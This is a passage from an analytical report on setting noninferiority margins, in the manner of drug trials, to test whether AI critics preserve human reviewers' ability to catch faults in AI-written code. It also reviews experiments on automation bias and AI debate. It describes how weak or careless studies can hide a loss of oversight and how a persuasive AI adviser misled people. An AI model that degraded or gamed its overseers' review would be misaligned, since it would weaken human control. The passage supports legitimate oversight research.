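Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight supports this approach because it measures effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also treats risk mitigation as the central objective. On this view, a catch rate matters because of the harm that missed faults cause.

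The extra harm from an assistant is the number of faulty cases, times the loss in the catch rate, times the average cost of a missed fault. Suppose the company in the running case receives 1,000 changes a month, of which 50 are faulty, and a missed fault costs 20 hours of repair work on average. A loss of 5 points then costs 50 hours a month. If the AI critic saves 100 hours of reviewing, the company breaks even at:

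loss = 100 / (50 × 20) = 0.10, or 10 points

The margin should be smaller than 10 points, because at that loss the company gains nothing. If a missed fault took up 200 hours, the break-even loss would be 1 point. The same calculation covers false alarms. If each one wastes half an hour, a 5-point rise in the false-alarm rate on the 950 sound changes wastes about 24 hours a month. The evaluator can weigh both kinds of error against the time saved, which is not possible with a preserved fraction.

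A harm-based margin can become very wide. If the AI agents improve until only 10 changes in 1,000 are faulty, and the critic still saves 100 hours, the break-even loss rises from 10 points to 50. This may well exceed M1, the upper limit that the FDA sets for drugs. In oversight, a harm-based margin above M1 implies that the company could end human review and still be better off. That may be true, but a company that believes it should argue openly for ending review. Reporting that the assistant has preserved oversight would mislead anyone who relies on the reviewers. M1 should therefore remain the upper limit, and the company should use the harm calculation to choose how far below M1 to set the margin.

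The method's weak point is its estimate of the average time lost to a missed fault. Suppose one missed fault in 1,000 causes a disaster that takes 10,000 hours to repair. Such disasters would account for 10 of the 20 hours assumed above. A company that has never had one would probably leave them out and set a margin twice as wide as it should be.

### A separate margin for severe faults

An overall catch rate can also hide a drop in the catch rate for severe faults. Suppose that 5% of faults are severe. With an AI critic, reviewers catch 81% of minor faults instead of 80%, but only 50% of severe ones instead of 90%. The overall catch rate falls from 80.5% to about 79.5%, so the critic would pass a large enough noninferiority study with a 5-point margin. If a severe fault does 100 times as much damage as a minor one, the total damage from missed faults nearly quadruples.

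Weighting faults by severity would reveal the problem, but the result would depend heavily on the factor of 100, which is a guess. A separate margin for severe faults requires only deciding which faults are severe. Drug policy has a precedent for this. The FDA cites a 1995 statement in which President Clinton and Vice President Gore called it essential that a new treatment be as effective as approved alternatives when the disease is life-threatening, can cause irreversible harm, or is contagious and has serious consequences for others.

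If unassisted reviewers catch 90% of severe faults, a 5-point margin requires about 757 severe faults per group. An evaluator of oversight can plant that many and then reweight the overall catch rate to match the real mix of faults, whereas a drug trial has to wait for deaths and strokes to occur. The harder part is probably inventing hundreds of severe faults that look realistic. Adding a third margin also lowers a harmless assistant's chance of passing every test from 81% to 73%, if it has a 90% chance of passing each one and the tests are independent.

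AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) gives a reason to also separate cases by whether the assistant is right. In the experiment it describes, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. Higher concern for emergencies and lower concern for other patients counted as better performance. Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI, so a fall of 100% means that they no longer distinguished them at all. In the worst cases, the assistant therefore eliminated the equivalent of M1.

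An average could easily hide this. If nine cases in ten were of the most helpful kind and one in ten of the most misleading, the midpoints of those ranges would give an average improvement of about 43%. In the running case, the evaluator could run the critic on every planted fault beforehand and set one margin for the faults it flags and another for those it misses. If reviewers search less carefully where the critic flags nothing, the loss will show up in the faults it misses.

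### Lower accuracy on more changes

The margins so far apply to changes that someone reads, but the critic may also let reviewers read more changes. Suppose unassisted reviewers have time for 30% of changes and catch 80% of the faults in them, which is 24% of all faults. With the critic, they read 90% of changes and catch 70% of the faults in them, which is 63% of all faults. The catch rate in the changes they read drops by 10 points, which fails a 5-point margin, but they find more than twice as many faults overall.

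Coverage of 30% is realistic for some teams. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI in open-source AI repositories. Among accounts it classes as fleet operators, which show the strongest evidence of automation, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

The figures of 24% and 63%, like the earlier ones for 68% coverage, assume that unread changes are faulty as often as the rest. But sensible reviewers would start with the riskiest changes. If the riskiest 30% contain 70% of the faults, unassisted review finds 56% of all faults. Assisted review finds at most 70%, so its advantage shrinks from 39 points to 14 or less. Unassisted review would find more faults only if the riskiest 30% contained more than 87.5% of the faults in the changes that assisted reviewers would read. Few teams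 can predict faults that well, so the argument from volume holds even when reviewers are fairly good at choosing what to read.

The argument from volume is weaker for severe faults. Suppose that reviewers already read every change to the code that handles payments and passwords, and that all the severe faults are there. Wider coverage then doesn't help them catch severe faults, and the share they catch falls from 80% to 70%. The company would find more faults in total but let through 50% more severe ones. An evaluator can accept the argument for ordinary faults and still set a margin on accuracy per change for severe ones.

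The argument also depends on reviewers still catching 70% when they read three times as many changes. *Comprehension Audits* found that by June 2026 the rate of human comments per thousand lines in AI-assisted changes had dropped to 36% of its early 2024 level. The drop is consistent with more superficial reading, though better code would also attract fewer comments. The study therefore has to measure the catch rate at the workload reviewers will have. Reading more changes also produces more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, reviewers would wrongly flag about 86 of every 1,000 changes instead of 29.

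If the margin applies to total faults found, the claim also depends on coverage, the share of changes the team reads. On the original assumptions, the assisted team needs to read at least 34% of changes to match the 24% of faults that the unassisted team finds. A company that introduced the critic and then cut its reviewing staff could fall below that level even if the critic, and how accurately people use it, stayed the same.

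### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who use language models to label data have developed a noninferiority test of their own. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, address the question of when a model may replace human annotators, the people who label items such as reviews or medical images. They assume that no answer key exists, so they score everyone by agreement with other annotators:

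1. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels them too.
2. The test leaves out one person and compares that person's labels and the model's with the labels of everyone else.
3. It computes the share of items on which the model agrees with the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
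4. The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a tolerance, ε.
5. The test repeats this for every person, with a correction for multiple comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The tolerance, ε, allows the model to do somewhat worse than a human annotator because it costs less. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose an expert and a model tie on 70 of 100 items, the expert does better on 24, and the model does better on 6. The difference is 18 points, which is within the tolerance of 20. With enough items at these rates, the model would count as beating the expert, even though the expert does better four times as often.

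The choice of ε can decide the outcome. In one dataset, experts judged the emotional support that language models gave to queer teenagers. Two models passed at an ε of 0.2, but at 0.1 the best-performing model failed no matter how many items the test used.

A margin derived from M1 is based on what the comparator contributes, whereas ε is based mainly on what the comparator costs. Calderon and colleagues recommend a smaller ε when annotators are unreliable, which fits the logic of M1 because unreliable annotators contribute less. But the test does not require ε to be smaller than the annotators' advantage over random labelling. Calderon and colleagues identified 0.05 to 0.3 as the useful range of ε because almost all models failed below it and almost all passed above it. Choosing ε this way makes the test good at separating current models, but does little to establish how much loss is acceptable.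 They add that researchers may use any value they can reasonably justify, including by the consequences of mistakes, which would bring ε closer to a harm-based margin.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the test, ties the margin to agreement among humans. It measures how well a panel of annotators agree, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It then replaces one person's label on each item with the model's and measures agreement again. With panels of three, agreement may fall by at most a tenth of the human disagreement. If human agreement is 0.6, disagreement is 0.4 and the margin is 0.04.

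This margin can be compared with an M1. The counterpart of a placebo would be a labeller who picks at random, using each label as often as people do. Replacing one person in a panel of three with this labeller leaves one pair who agree as before and two pairs who agree only by chance, so agreement falls by two thirds. That fall is the most the human annotator can have contributed.

| Human agreement | Fall caused by a random labeller | Margin | Share of the annotator's contribution that may be lost |
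|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 135% |
| 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.080 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.267 | 0.060 | 23% |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.040 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.600 | 0.010 | 2% |

The margin exceeds M1 when human agreement is below about 0.13, so at an agreement of 0.1 a model that labels at random can pass. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random model passed only when human agreement was below 0.1, and they advise against using the test when agreement is under 0.2. Above 0.2, the margin soon becomes stricter than the usual rule of preserving half of M1.

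Omar and colleagues also justify their tolerance with simulations, which are a better reason for it than the pass rates of existing models. They simulated annotators and models with known true accuracy, and chose a tolerance of a tenth because it separated good models from bad ones. With 200 items, the test passed 98% of the models that were more accurate than the annotators and fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. On an image dataset with an answer key, it passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

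Neither test can replace a study of overseers, however. Both evaluate a model that replaces a person, while AI-assisted oversight keeps the person and changes what that person sees. Both also reward agreement with people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal model under their test reproduces the majority vote. If most reviewers overlook a fault, a model scores better by overlooking it too than by finding it. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared by people and models limit every test that relies on human labels. An evaluator of oversight is especially interested in the faults that most people miss, and needs planted faults to measure them.

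### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems during use. It sets no minimum catch rate and no largest acceptable loss. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

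The article's only numerical requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work. The rule sets how many people must check, but not how accurate they must be. If each person independently catches 80% of false identifications, 4% get past both, but if each catches 50%, 25% do.

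The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which fits a harm-based margin better than a preserved fraction. But Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, companies could present virtually any arrangement as compliant and justify it afterwards as the best one possible. Fixing the margin before the study would make such justifications harder.

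Companies still have time to set a margin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A draft European standard on human oversight, published in Germany as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes clauses on testing for automation bias and on limits to residual risk. A numerical tolerance would fit naturally in these clauses. The public enquiry on the draft ran until 7 October 2026.

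Even with an agreed margin, noninferiority alone could not show that a company meets Article 14, because the article requires effective oversight and does not specify a comparator. In the example at the start of this section, human review raised the share of faults caught from 40% to 55%. Assisted reviewers who matched that performance would still let through 45% of all faults, and a regulator would have to decide whether the original reviewers had been effective.

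## Why a weak study can find no loss

A well-chosen margin offers no protection if the study could not have detected a loss of that size. Statisticians call the ability to detect such a loss assay sensitivity. The FDA considers it essential to a noninferiority trial because two drugs can perform alike either because both worked or because neither did.

The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), an international guideline that the agency adopted, gives depression and anxiety as examples of conditions for which effective drugs often fail to beat placebo, even in well-run trials. In such a trial, a placebo could look noninferior to an antidepressant. Similarly, if reviewers with and without an AI critic both catch 10% of some very subtle faults, the critic may be harmless, or the faults may have been too hard for either group.

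### How carelessness helps a study pass

Most mistakes in running a trial make the two groups look more alike, which hurts the sponsor of a superiority trial, who is trying to show a difference, but helps the sponsor of a noninferiority trial. Schumi and Wittes write that noninferiority trials "tend to reward the careless" and describe a botched randomisation in which half of each group receives the new treatment and half the old one. Both groups then get the same mix of treatments, so even a much worse treatment is likely to pass. If a company mixed up its reviewers' accounts in this way, it could approve an AI critic that halved their catch rate.

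The FDA adds that sponsors have less incentive to prevent such mistakes when they hope to find no difference. Some mistakes work against the sponsor because they add random variation, which widens the confidence interval. This widening gives little protection when the outcome is simply "caught" or "missed", because the interval's width then depends mainly on the catch rates and the number of faults.

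A larger study doesn't help either. If mistakes shrink a true loss of 10 points to an apparent 4, more data will only make the estimate of 4 more precise.

### Faults that are too easy or too hard

*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) gives medical examples of both problems. Adults in regions where malaria is common often recover from it without treatment, so a trial of an ineffective drug can show excellent results. Heart patients who can already exercise fairly well may have little room to improve, whichever treatment they receive.

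Suppose 60% of the planted faults are so obvious that every reviewer catches them and 20% are so obscure that nobody does. On the remaining 20%, the critic lowers the catch rate from 70% to 55%. The overall catch rate then falls by 3 points, from 74% to 71%, so a large enough study would find the critic noninferior at a 5-point margin.

If the company's real faults have the same mix, 3 points is the right answer. The result is misleading when the planted faults differ from the real ones, which could easily happen if someone has to invent hundreds of faults quickly. Obvious faults are probably the more common problem, because they are easier to invent and verify.

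### Unreliable answer keys

Planting a fault tells the evaluator where it is, but someone still has to decide whether a reviewer found it. A comment such as "this function looks fragile" may or may not count. If the scorers record a share *a* of the caught faults as missed, and a share *b* of the missed faults as caught, then:

observed loss = (1 − a − b) × true loss

If a study misclassifies 15% of outcomes in each direction, a true loss of 7 percentage points appears as 4.9, which is within a 5-point noninferiority margin. Mo and colleagues describe a similar dilution in intensive care. If a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeat counts all deaths within 30 days, deaths from sepsis and other causes will obscure a difference between the drugs.

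The problem is worse when the answer key consists of expert verdicts on real code changes, because experts can disagree too often to supply a reliable one. In METR's study of AI-written patches, maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written patches that their projects had already accepted.

Scorers can also favour one group. The FDA's 2001 guideline warns that people who know which treatment a patient received may judge the outcome differently, and it recommends using assessors who don't know. An evaluator can keep scorers from knowing which reviews had help from the critic by removing every sign of it before scoring.

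### Unassisted reviewers who use AI

Reviewers in an unassisted group can open a chatbot in another window, while patients in a drug trial's control group usually cannot get the new drug. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 specialists who had run experiments on how AI affects human performance. One of them expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials for this reason. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, warns that control participants may use AI "after hours". They may also encounter it by accident, because search engines now include AI-generated answers.

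How often this happens depends on who takes part. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran an online survey about drones and recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. They judged that under 10% of respondents recruited through Prolific had used a language model for their written answers, compared with over 80% of those recruited through Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases. Answering a survey is quite different from reviewing code, but the gap shows that an evaluator cannot assume a low rate.

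Detecting language model use is also difficult. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from online workers. Among the 44 who had noticed workers using language models, the most common clue was an AI-like writing style, which 63.6% mentioned. Only 20.5% said that workers had admitted it. Style would be little help in a code review study, where a reviewer may write just one line about each fault.

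Some participants avoid the unassisted condition. METR (2026) paid developers to work on their own tasks and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR concluded that its estimate of the time AI saves was probably too low. A study of oversight could similarly underestimate a loss if the reviewers who rely most on AI refuse to take part.

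The specialists Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested blocking AI sites, lending participants restricted laptops and monitoring the control group. They also suggested an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Asking people not to use AI may also help. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, they found no use among 50 respondents, although use there was already low. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting instead, and the quality of the answers fell.

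### Assisted reviewers who ignore the critic

If reviewers in the assisted group ignore the critic, they are effectively unassisted, and the observed loss shrinks again. In a rheumatoid arthritis trial that Mo and colleagues discuss, doctors tried to show that patients whose disease was under control could safely take smaller doses. Of the 121 patients assigned to reduced doses, 45 stayed on the full dose, while 9 of the 59 assigned to the full dose reduced it. If the patients who didn't follow their assignment were typical, comparing the groups as assigned would show only about half of any true difference.

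In *Statistical considerations in the design and analysis of non-inferiority trials*, Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020) simulated trials to measure the effect of patients switching treatments. Each trial had 505 patients per group and a margin of 10 percentage points. They made the new treatment exactly 10 points worse, so it should have passed only 2.5% of the time. When 10% of the patients in each group received the other group's treatment, it passed 8% to 10% of the time.

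In each group, 90% of patients now get their assigned treatment and 10% get the other, so a 10-point difference appears as 8 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10). If 40% of patients fail on the old treatment and 50% on the new one, a standard approximation gives a 9% chance of passing, in line with the simulation. With 2,000 patients per group, the chance would rise to about 25%, because the narrower interval makes it easier to rule out a 10-point loss when the apparent loss is 8.

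The same arithmetic applies to reviewers. If 20% of the unassisted group secretly use a similar critic and 10% of the assisted group ignore theirs, the study would measure 70% of the true loss. The scoring errors described above also leave 70%, and the two effects multiply, so a true loss of 10 points would appear as 4.9.

Leaving out the people who broke the study's rules can introduce a new bias. In the arthritis trial, patients whose disease was poorly controlled went back to the full dose. Those who stayed on reduced doses were probably the milder cases, which made the reduced dose look safer than it was. Among reviewers, the bias could go either way. Leaving out those who ignore the critic makes the assisted group look worse if they are confident experts, but better if they are careless. According to Schumi and Wittes, European and American regulators want to see success both with everyone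 included and with only those who followed the protocol. Schumi and Wittes prefer to include everyone in the main analysis and to prevent deviations through careful design and monitoring.

The evaluator can also divide the observed loss by the difference in AI use between the groups. If 90% of the assisted group and 10% of the unassisted group used a critic, an observed loss of 4 points becomes 4 / 0.8, or 5 points. Mo and colleagues found that this kind of correction removes the bias even when nobody knows why people switched, but that it usually needs a large sample. The interval also has to be divided by 0.8, which makes it 25% wider. The evaluator needs to know who actually used AI, which is a good reason to offer an amnesty. The correction also assumes that group assignment affects reviewers only through their use of AI, but reviewers who know they are working alone may try harder.

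Whether to correct for ignored assistance depends on the purpose of the study. If reviewers will ignore the critic as often in their daily work as in the study, the company should expect the uncorrected loss. If they ignore it only because it is new to them, the loss may grow once they start to trust it.

### Sessions too short for habits to form

A reviewer who has just been given a critic may check everything it reports and still search the rest of the code. After the critic has been right for several weeks, the reviewer may search less. A two-hour session would be too short to show the change. Mo and colleagues describe a similar problem in malaria trials, where ending a trial before all the relapses have occurred favours the drug that stays in the body longer.

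The 29 developers in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* each spent about two hours on their reviews. In that time they started concentrating on the places the automated review pointed to, but the study cannot show what they would do after a month. A short session could also hide a benefit, because unassisted reviewers may tire towards the end of a long day, when a critic might help them most.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists short, artificial tasks among the reasons results may not carry over to real work. However, Paskov and colleagues' specialists pointed out that longer studies give participants more time to exchange tips or get hold of forbidden tools, and that the AI supplier may change the model partway through. An evaluator could reduce the last problem by fixing the model version, and could run most of the study in short sessions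 while following a smaller group for several weeks.

### Faults that are far more common than in real work

In the running case, 5% of changes are faulty. At that rate, a study with 1,345 planted faults per group would need 26,900 changes per group. Making half the changes faulty reduces this to 2,690, so evaluators have a strong reason to do it.

The higher rate changes what reviewers learn about the critic. Suppose the critic comments on 70% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones. The table shows what reviewers can infer at each rate when it does not comment.

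| Share of changes that are faulty | Changes without a comment, per 1,000 | Faulty changes among them | Chance that an uncommented change is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 870 | 15 | 1.7% |
| 50% | 600 | 150 | 25% |

In real work, a reviewer who skips the changes the critic did not comment on will seldom notice any harm. In the study, one in four of those changes is faulty, so reviewers who receive feedback or read a few of them soon learn to keep looking for faults. The study could then find no loss even though the critic would make the same people careless at work.

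Reviewers who expect many faults may also flag more readily, which raises the catch rates in both groups and leaves less room for a difference. Keeping faults rare throughout would be the most realistic option but would require the most reviewing. A compromise is to have reviewers work at a realistic fault rate long enough to form normal habits, then raise the rate without telling them. The evaluator should count mainly the first faults after the increase, before reviewers adjust.

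### Many judgements from few reviewers

The weaknesses described so far shrink the observed loss, whereas treating repeated judgements by the same person as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. Correcting this requires multiplying the standard error by the square root of the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is the same factor that increased the required sample size earlier.

In the earlier worked example, each group reviewed 400 planted faults, and the loss of 2 points had an interval from −3.6 to 7.6. The critic passed at a margin of 10. Suppose that only ten reviewers in each group produced these results, with 40 faults each and a correlation of 0.1:

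- The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9.
- The standard error rises from 2.9 to about 6.4 points.
- The interval runs from about −10.5 to 14.5, so the critic fails.

An evaluator who ignored the correlation would pass a critic with a true loss of 10 points about 19% of the time instead of 2.5%. With so few reviewers, a proper analysis would widen the interval a little further. If reviewers in a team influence each other, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends considering this when choosing whether to randomise people or groups. Assigning whole teams prevents the critic's influence from spreading to the unassisted group, but m, the number of faults per reviewer, then becomes the number of faults per team, which increases the design effect.

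A study can also miss a loss because it uses too few different faults. Suppose the critic misses 30% of all faults, and assistance lowers the catch rate by 30 points on those faults but doesn't change it on the others. The true loss is 9 points. If a study shows the same 20 faults to everyone, there is about an 11% chance that the critic misses three or fewer of them. The average loss on that set is then at most 4.5 points, and recruiting more reviewers won't correct the underestimate. The evaluator needs more faults and an analysis that treats both reviewers and faults as samples from larger populations.

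### Blind spots that the critic shares with the coding agent

An overall catch rate can hide a total failure on one type of fault, just as it can hide a drop on severe faults. Such a failure is a particular danger when the critic and the coding agent are built on the same model or similarly trained models, because the critic may not recognise a mistake that the agent did not recognise.

The published figures from Yang and colleagues' benchmark imply that the best AI reviewer missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Those bugs could go uncaught if people relied on such a reviewer. The benchmark does not show how many of them a coding agent would also tend to introduce.

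Suppose 5% of the planted faults belong to a shared blind spot. Unassisted reviewers catch 60% of these, but assisted reviewers catch none because they trust the critic when it flags nothing. On all other faults, the critic raises the catch rate from 80% to 83%. The overall catch rate falls only from 79% to 78.9%, so the critic would easily pass a large study.

Real faults may have a very different mix. Coding agents often check their own work and correct the mistakes they recognise, so the mistakes left in what they submit will mostly be ones they missed. If 40% of the real faults fall into the shared blind spot, the catch rate at work drops from 72% to about 50%.

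The evaluator can reduce this risk by taking some of the planted faults from mistakes the same agent made in earlier work and people later discovered, though this still leaves out mistakes nobody has found. The evaluator also needs to report results by type of fault. Detecting a total failure on one type does not take many faults. If unassisted reviewers catch 12 of 20 such faults and assisted reviewers catch none, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, provided the results come from a reasonable number of reviewers.

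### Checking that the study could have found a loss

A study that finds a significant difference shows that it could detect one. In the earlier table of invented results, the assisted reviewers in the study with 4,000 faults per group were noninferior but significantly worse. That result may embarrass the critic's developer, but it is more convincing than a finding of no difference from a study with unknown sensitivity.

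When a study finds no difference, a no-review arm, which uses only the automatic tests, provides a basic check. If unassisted reviewers catch hardly more faults than the tests alone, the study cannot show that assistance preserves the reviewers' contribution. Passing this check shows only that the study can detect a complete loss of review. If every planted fault is obvious, reviewers will do far better than the tests, but a reviewer who pays half as much attention might still catch them all.

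Planted faults of graded difficulty help to detect a partial loss. The evaluator can try the faults on a separate group of unassisted reviewers and choose some that about 90% of them catch, some that 60% catch and some that 30% catch. The unassisted group in the main study should catch each set at about the same rate. If it instead catches about 60% of the faults at every level, the scoring may be unreliable or some reviewers may be using AI. In trials without a placebo group, the European Medicines Agency expects the sponsor to make a similar comparison between the old drug's results and those from earlier trials. If they differ, the planned margin may no longer be appropriate.

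A more direct check, with a precedent in drug safety research, is to give a third group of reviewers a deliberately poor assistant. Under the FDA's 2001 guideline, a study meant to show that a drug does not cause a certain side effect should ordinarily include another drug that does. ICH's *E14 Questions and Answers* (2012), from the international body that harmonises drug guidelines, applies the idea to tests of whether a drug disturbs the heart's electrical rhythm. It recommends a positive control, a treatment known to affect the rhythm, to establish that the study could have detected a disturbance.

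In the running case, the evaluator could suppress the real critic's comments on a random selection of faults. The weakened critic should be bad enough to cause a loss about as large as the margin, but not so bad that reviewers notice and stop using it. If unassisted reviewers catch 80% of faults and the weakened critic lowers this to 75%, a study needs about 1,460 planted faults per group for a 90% chance of finding a significant difference. That is slightly more than the 1,345 per group that the main comparison needs at a 5-point margin.

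If the study fails to detect the harm from the poor assistant, a passing result for the real critic means little. The faults may have been too easy to find, the sessions too short, or the reviewers too suspicious to rely on either assistant. The European Medicines Agency wants sponsors to state in the protocol how they will assess assay sensitivity. Evaluators should do the same, because a company could otherwise drop an inconvenient check after seeing the results.

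The poor assistant does not reveal every weakness in a study. Reviewers who use it may still do clearly worse than the unassisted group even when some of that group secretly use a good critic, so the evaluator has to monitor AI use separately. The poor assistant also cannot expose a blind spot that none of the planted faults represent.

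## What experiments on AI-assisted overseers have found

In most published experiments on people who judge with AI help, the researchers were looking for an improvement and had no reason to set a noninferiority margin. A reader can still check which losses the confidence interval rules out, although a margin chosen after seeing the results carries less weight than one fixed in advance. Of the studies below, only a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening set a margin, and none of the experiments on people judging AI outputs did.

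### Checking AI-written sentences

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared several kinds of assistance with unassisted work. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. Trained raters had already labelled all 1,918 sentences, and their labels served as the answer key. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Its verdict was right for 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for unassisted individuals.

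People had the most to add where the fact-checker was unsure, so the main experiments focused on the 280 sentences it was least confident about. It was right about only 60.5% of these. Ten groups of about 72 people each worked in parallel. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Jain and colleagues later repeated some of the comparisons with people who had more practice.

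The table gives the results for the 280 sentences. The intervals are approximate because they use standard errors calculated by dividing each difference by its published test statistic.

| Assistance | Accuracy, unassisted and assisted | Loss, with 95% interval (points) | Noninferior at 5 points? | Noninferior at 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results only | 67.3%, 68.7% | −1.4 (−6.8 to 4.0) | Yes | Yes |
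| Search results and selected evidence | 67.3%, 73.3% | −6.0 (−11.2 to −0.8) | Yes | Yes |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 67.3%, 64.9% | 2.4 (−2.8 to 7.6) | No | Yes |
| Full output with confidence, practised raters | 74.1%, 70.0% | 4.1 (1.3 to 6.9) | No | Yes |

Only the selected evidence clearly helped. The full output made practised raters significantly worse, yet it would have counted as noninferior at the 10-point margin typical of drug trials.

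Jain and colleagues report accuracy, which weights missed errors and false alarms equally. To judge oversight from these results, a reader would still need the separate rates of missed errors and false alarms.

Jain and colleagues also had the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of people decide the rest. Accuracy was 91.3% when the people saw the evidence and 89.3% when they worked alone. However, the assisted judgements came from a later round, which was open to people who had taken part before. When both versions ran in the same round, accuracy was 90.5% with the evidence and 90.3% without it. The 2-point advantage may therefore have come mostly from practice.

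Every form of assistance also made people slower in the main experiments, and search results alone slowed them most. A company willing to accept slightly less accuracy for faster review would have gained nothing from these assistants.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

Averages like those above can combine a large benefit when the advice is right with a large loss when it is wrong. Relying on wrong automated advice is often called automation bias, and measuring it requires analyzing the two kinds of cases separately.

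In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after a conversation with an AI adviser. The adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. The table shows their results beside those from two of Jain and colleagues' conditions.

| Assistance | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
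|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: evidence, reasoning and verdict | 71.3% alone, 86% assisted | 61.5% alone, about 45% assisted |
| Jain and colleagues: search results and evidence only | 71.3% alone, 79.3% assisted | 61.5% alone, 64.0% assisted |
| Rahman and colleagues: one AI adviser | 61.9% before, 83.9% after | 60.9% before, 37.4% after |

Showing people the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised their average accuracy from 67.3% to 69.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the sentences the fact-checker got wrong, their accuracy fell by about 16 points, with an interval of roughly 9 to 24, almost all of it beyond a 10-point margin. An evaluator who saw only the averages would miss this loss and conclude that the assistance was harmless.

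The average effect of assistance also depends on how often the AI is right. With these gains and losses, the two cancel out when the AI is right about 53% of the time. It was right 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences, so the average effect was slightly positive. If it had been right only 40% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, the average effect would have been a loss of about 4 points. An evaluator who plants faults therefore has to match the share that the critic misses in real work, or report results separately for the faults it catches and the faults it misses.

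Showing the evidence without a verdict seems to avoid this problem. Jain and colleagues describe it as the only form of assistance that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Accuracy when the AI was wrong rose by 2.5 points, but if the standard error was about 4 points, as the figures for the other conditions suggest, a loss of about 5 points is still possible. The finding is encouraging, but a noninferiority test on these cases would need more data.

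Warnings and bonuses did little to reduce over-reliance. Jain and colleagues told participants several times that the AI's output could be misleading. In another experiment, they offered to double people's hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. The bonus raised unassisted accuracy from about 61% to 67% on the cases the AI fact-checker got wrong, but people who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those cases than people who worked alone.

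In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose 22 points when the adviser was right and fell 23.5 points when it was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges who started with the right answer and then heard an adviser argue against it, about half abandoned it. The adviser's task was to persuade, so this is probably a harsher test than an ordinary code critic would pose, but it shows how much a fluent argument for the wrong answer can reduce accuracy.

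### Debate between two AI systems

One proposed remedy for persuasive but wrong advice is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. This should help if false arguments are easier to expose than to defend. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe the earlier evidence as mixed. Debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In a 2024 study where the debaters had no such advantage, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered without one.

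Rahman and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate. Accuracy after the debate was 10 points higher than after the single adviser, with an interval of about 4 to 16 points if the sessions are treated as independent. The true interval is wider because all 896 sessions came from 68 people.

Debate's advantage also depends on the single adviser being wrong half the time. If judges reacted to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment, an adviser that was right more than about two thirds of the time would have raised average accuracy by more than the debate did. Accuracy would still have fallen by 23.5 points when the adviser was wrong. A company might then choose the adviser if it cared mainly about average accuracy, or debate if it feared the AI's own mistakes.

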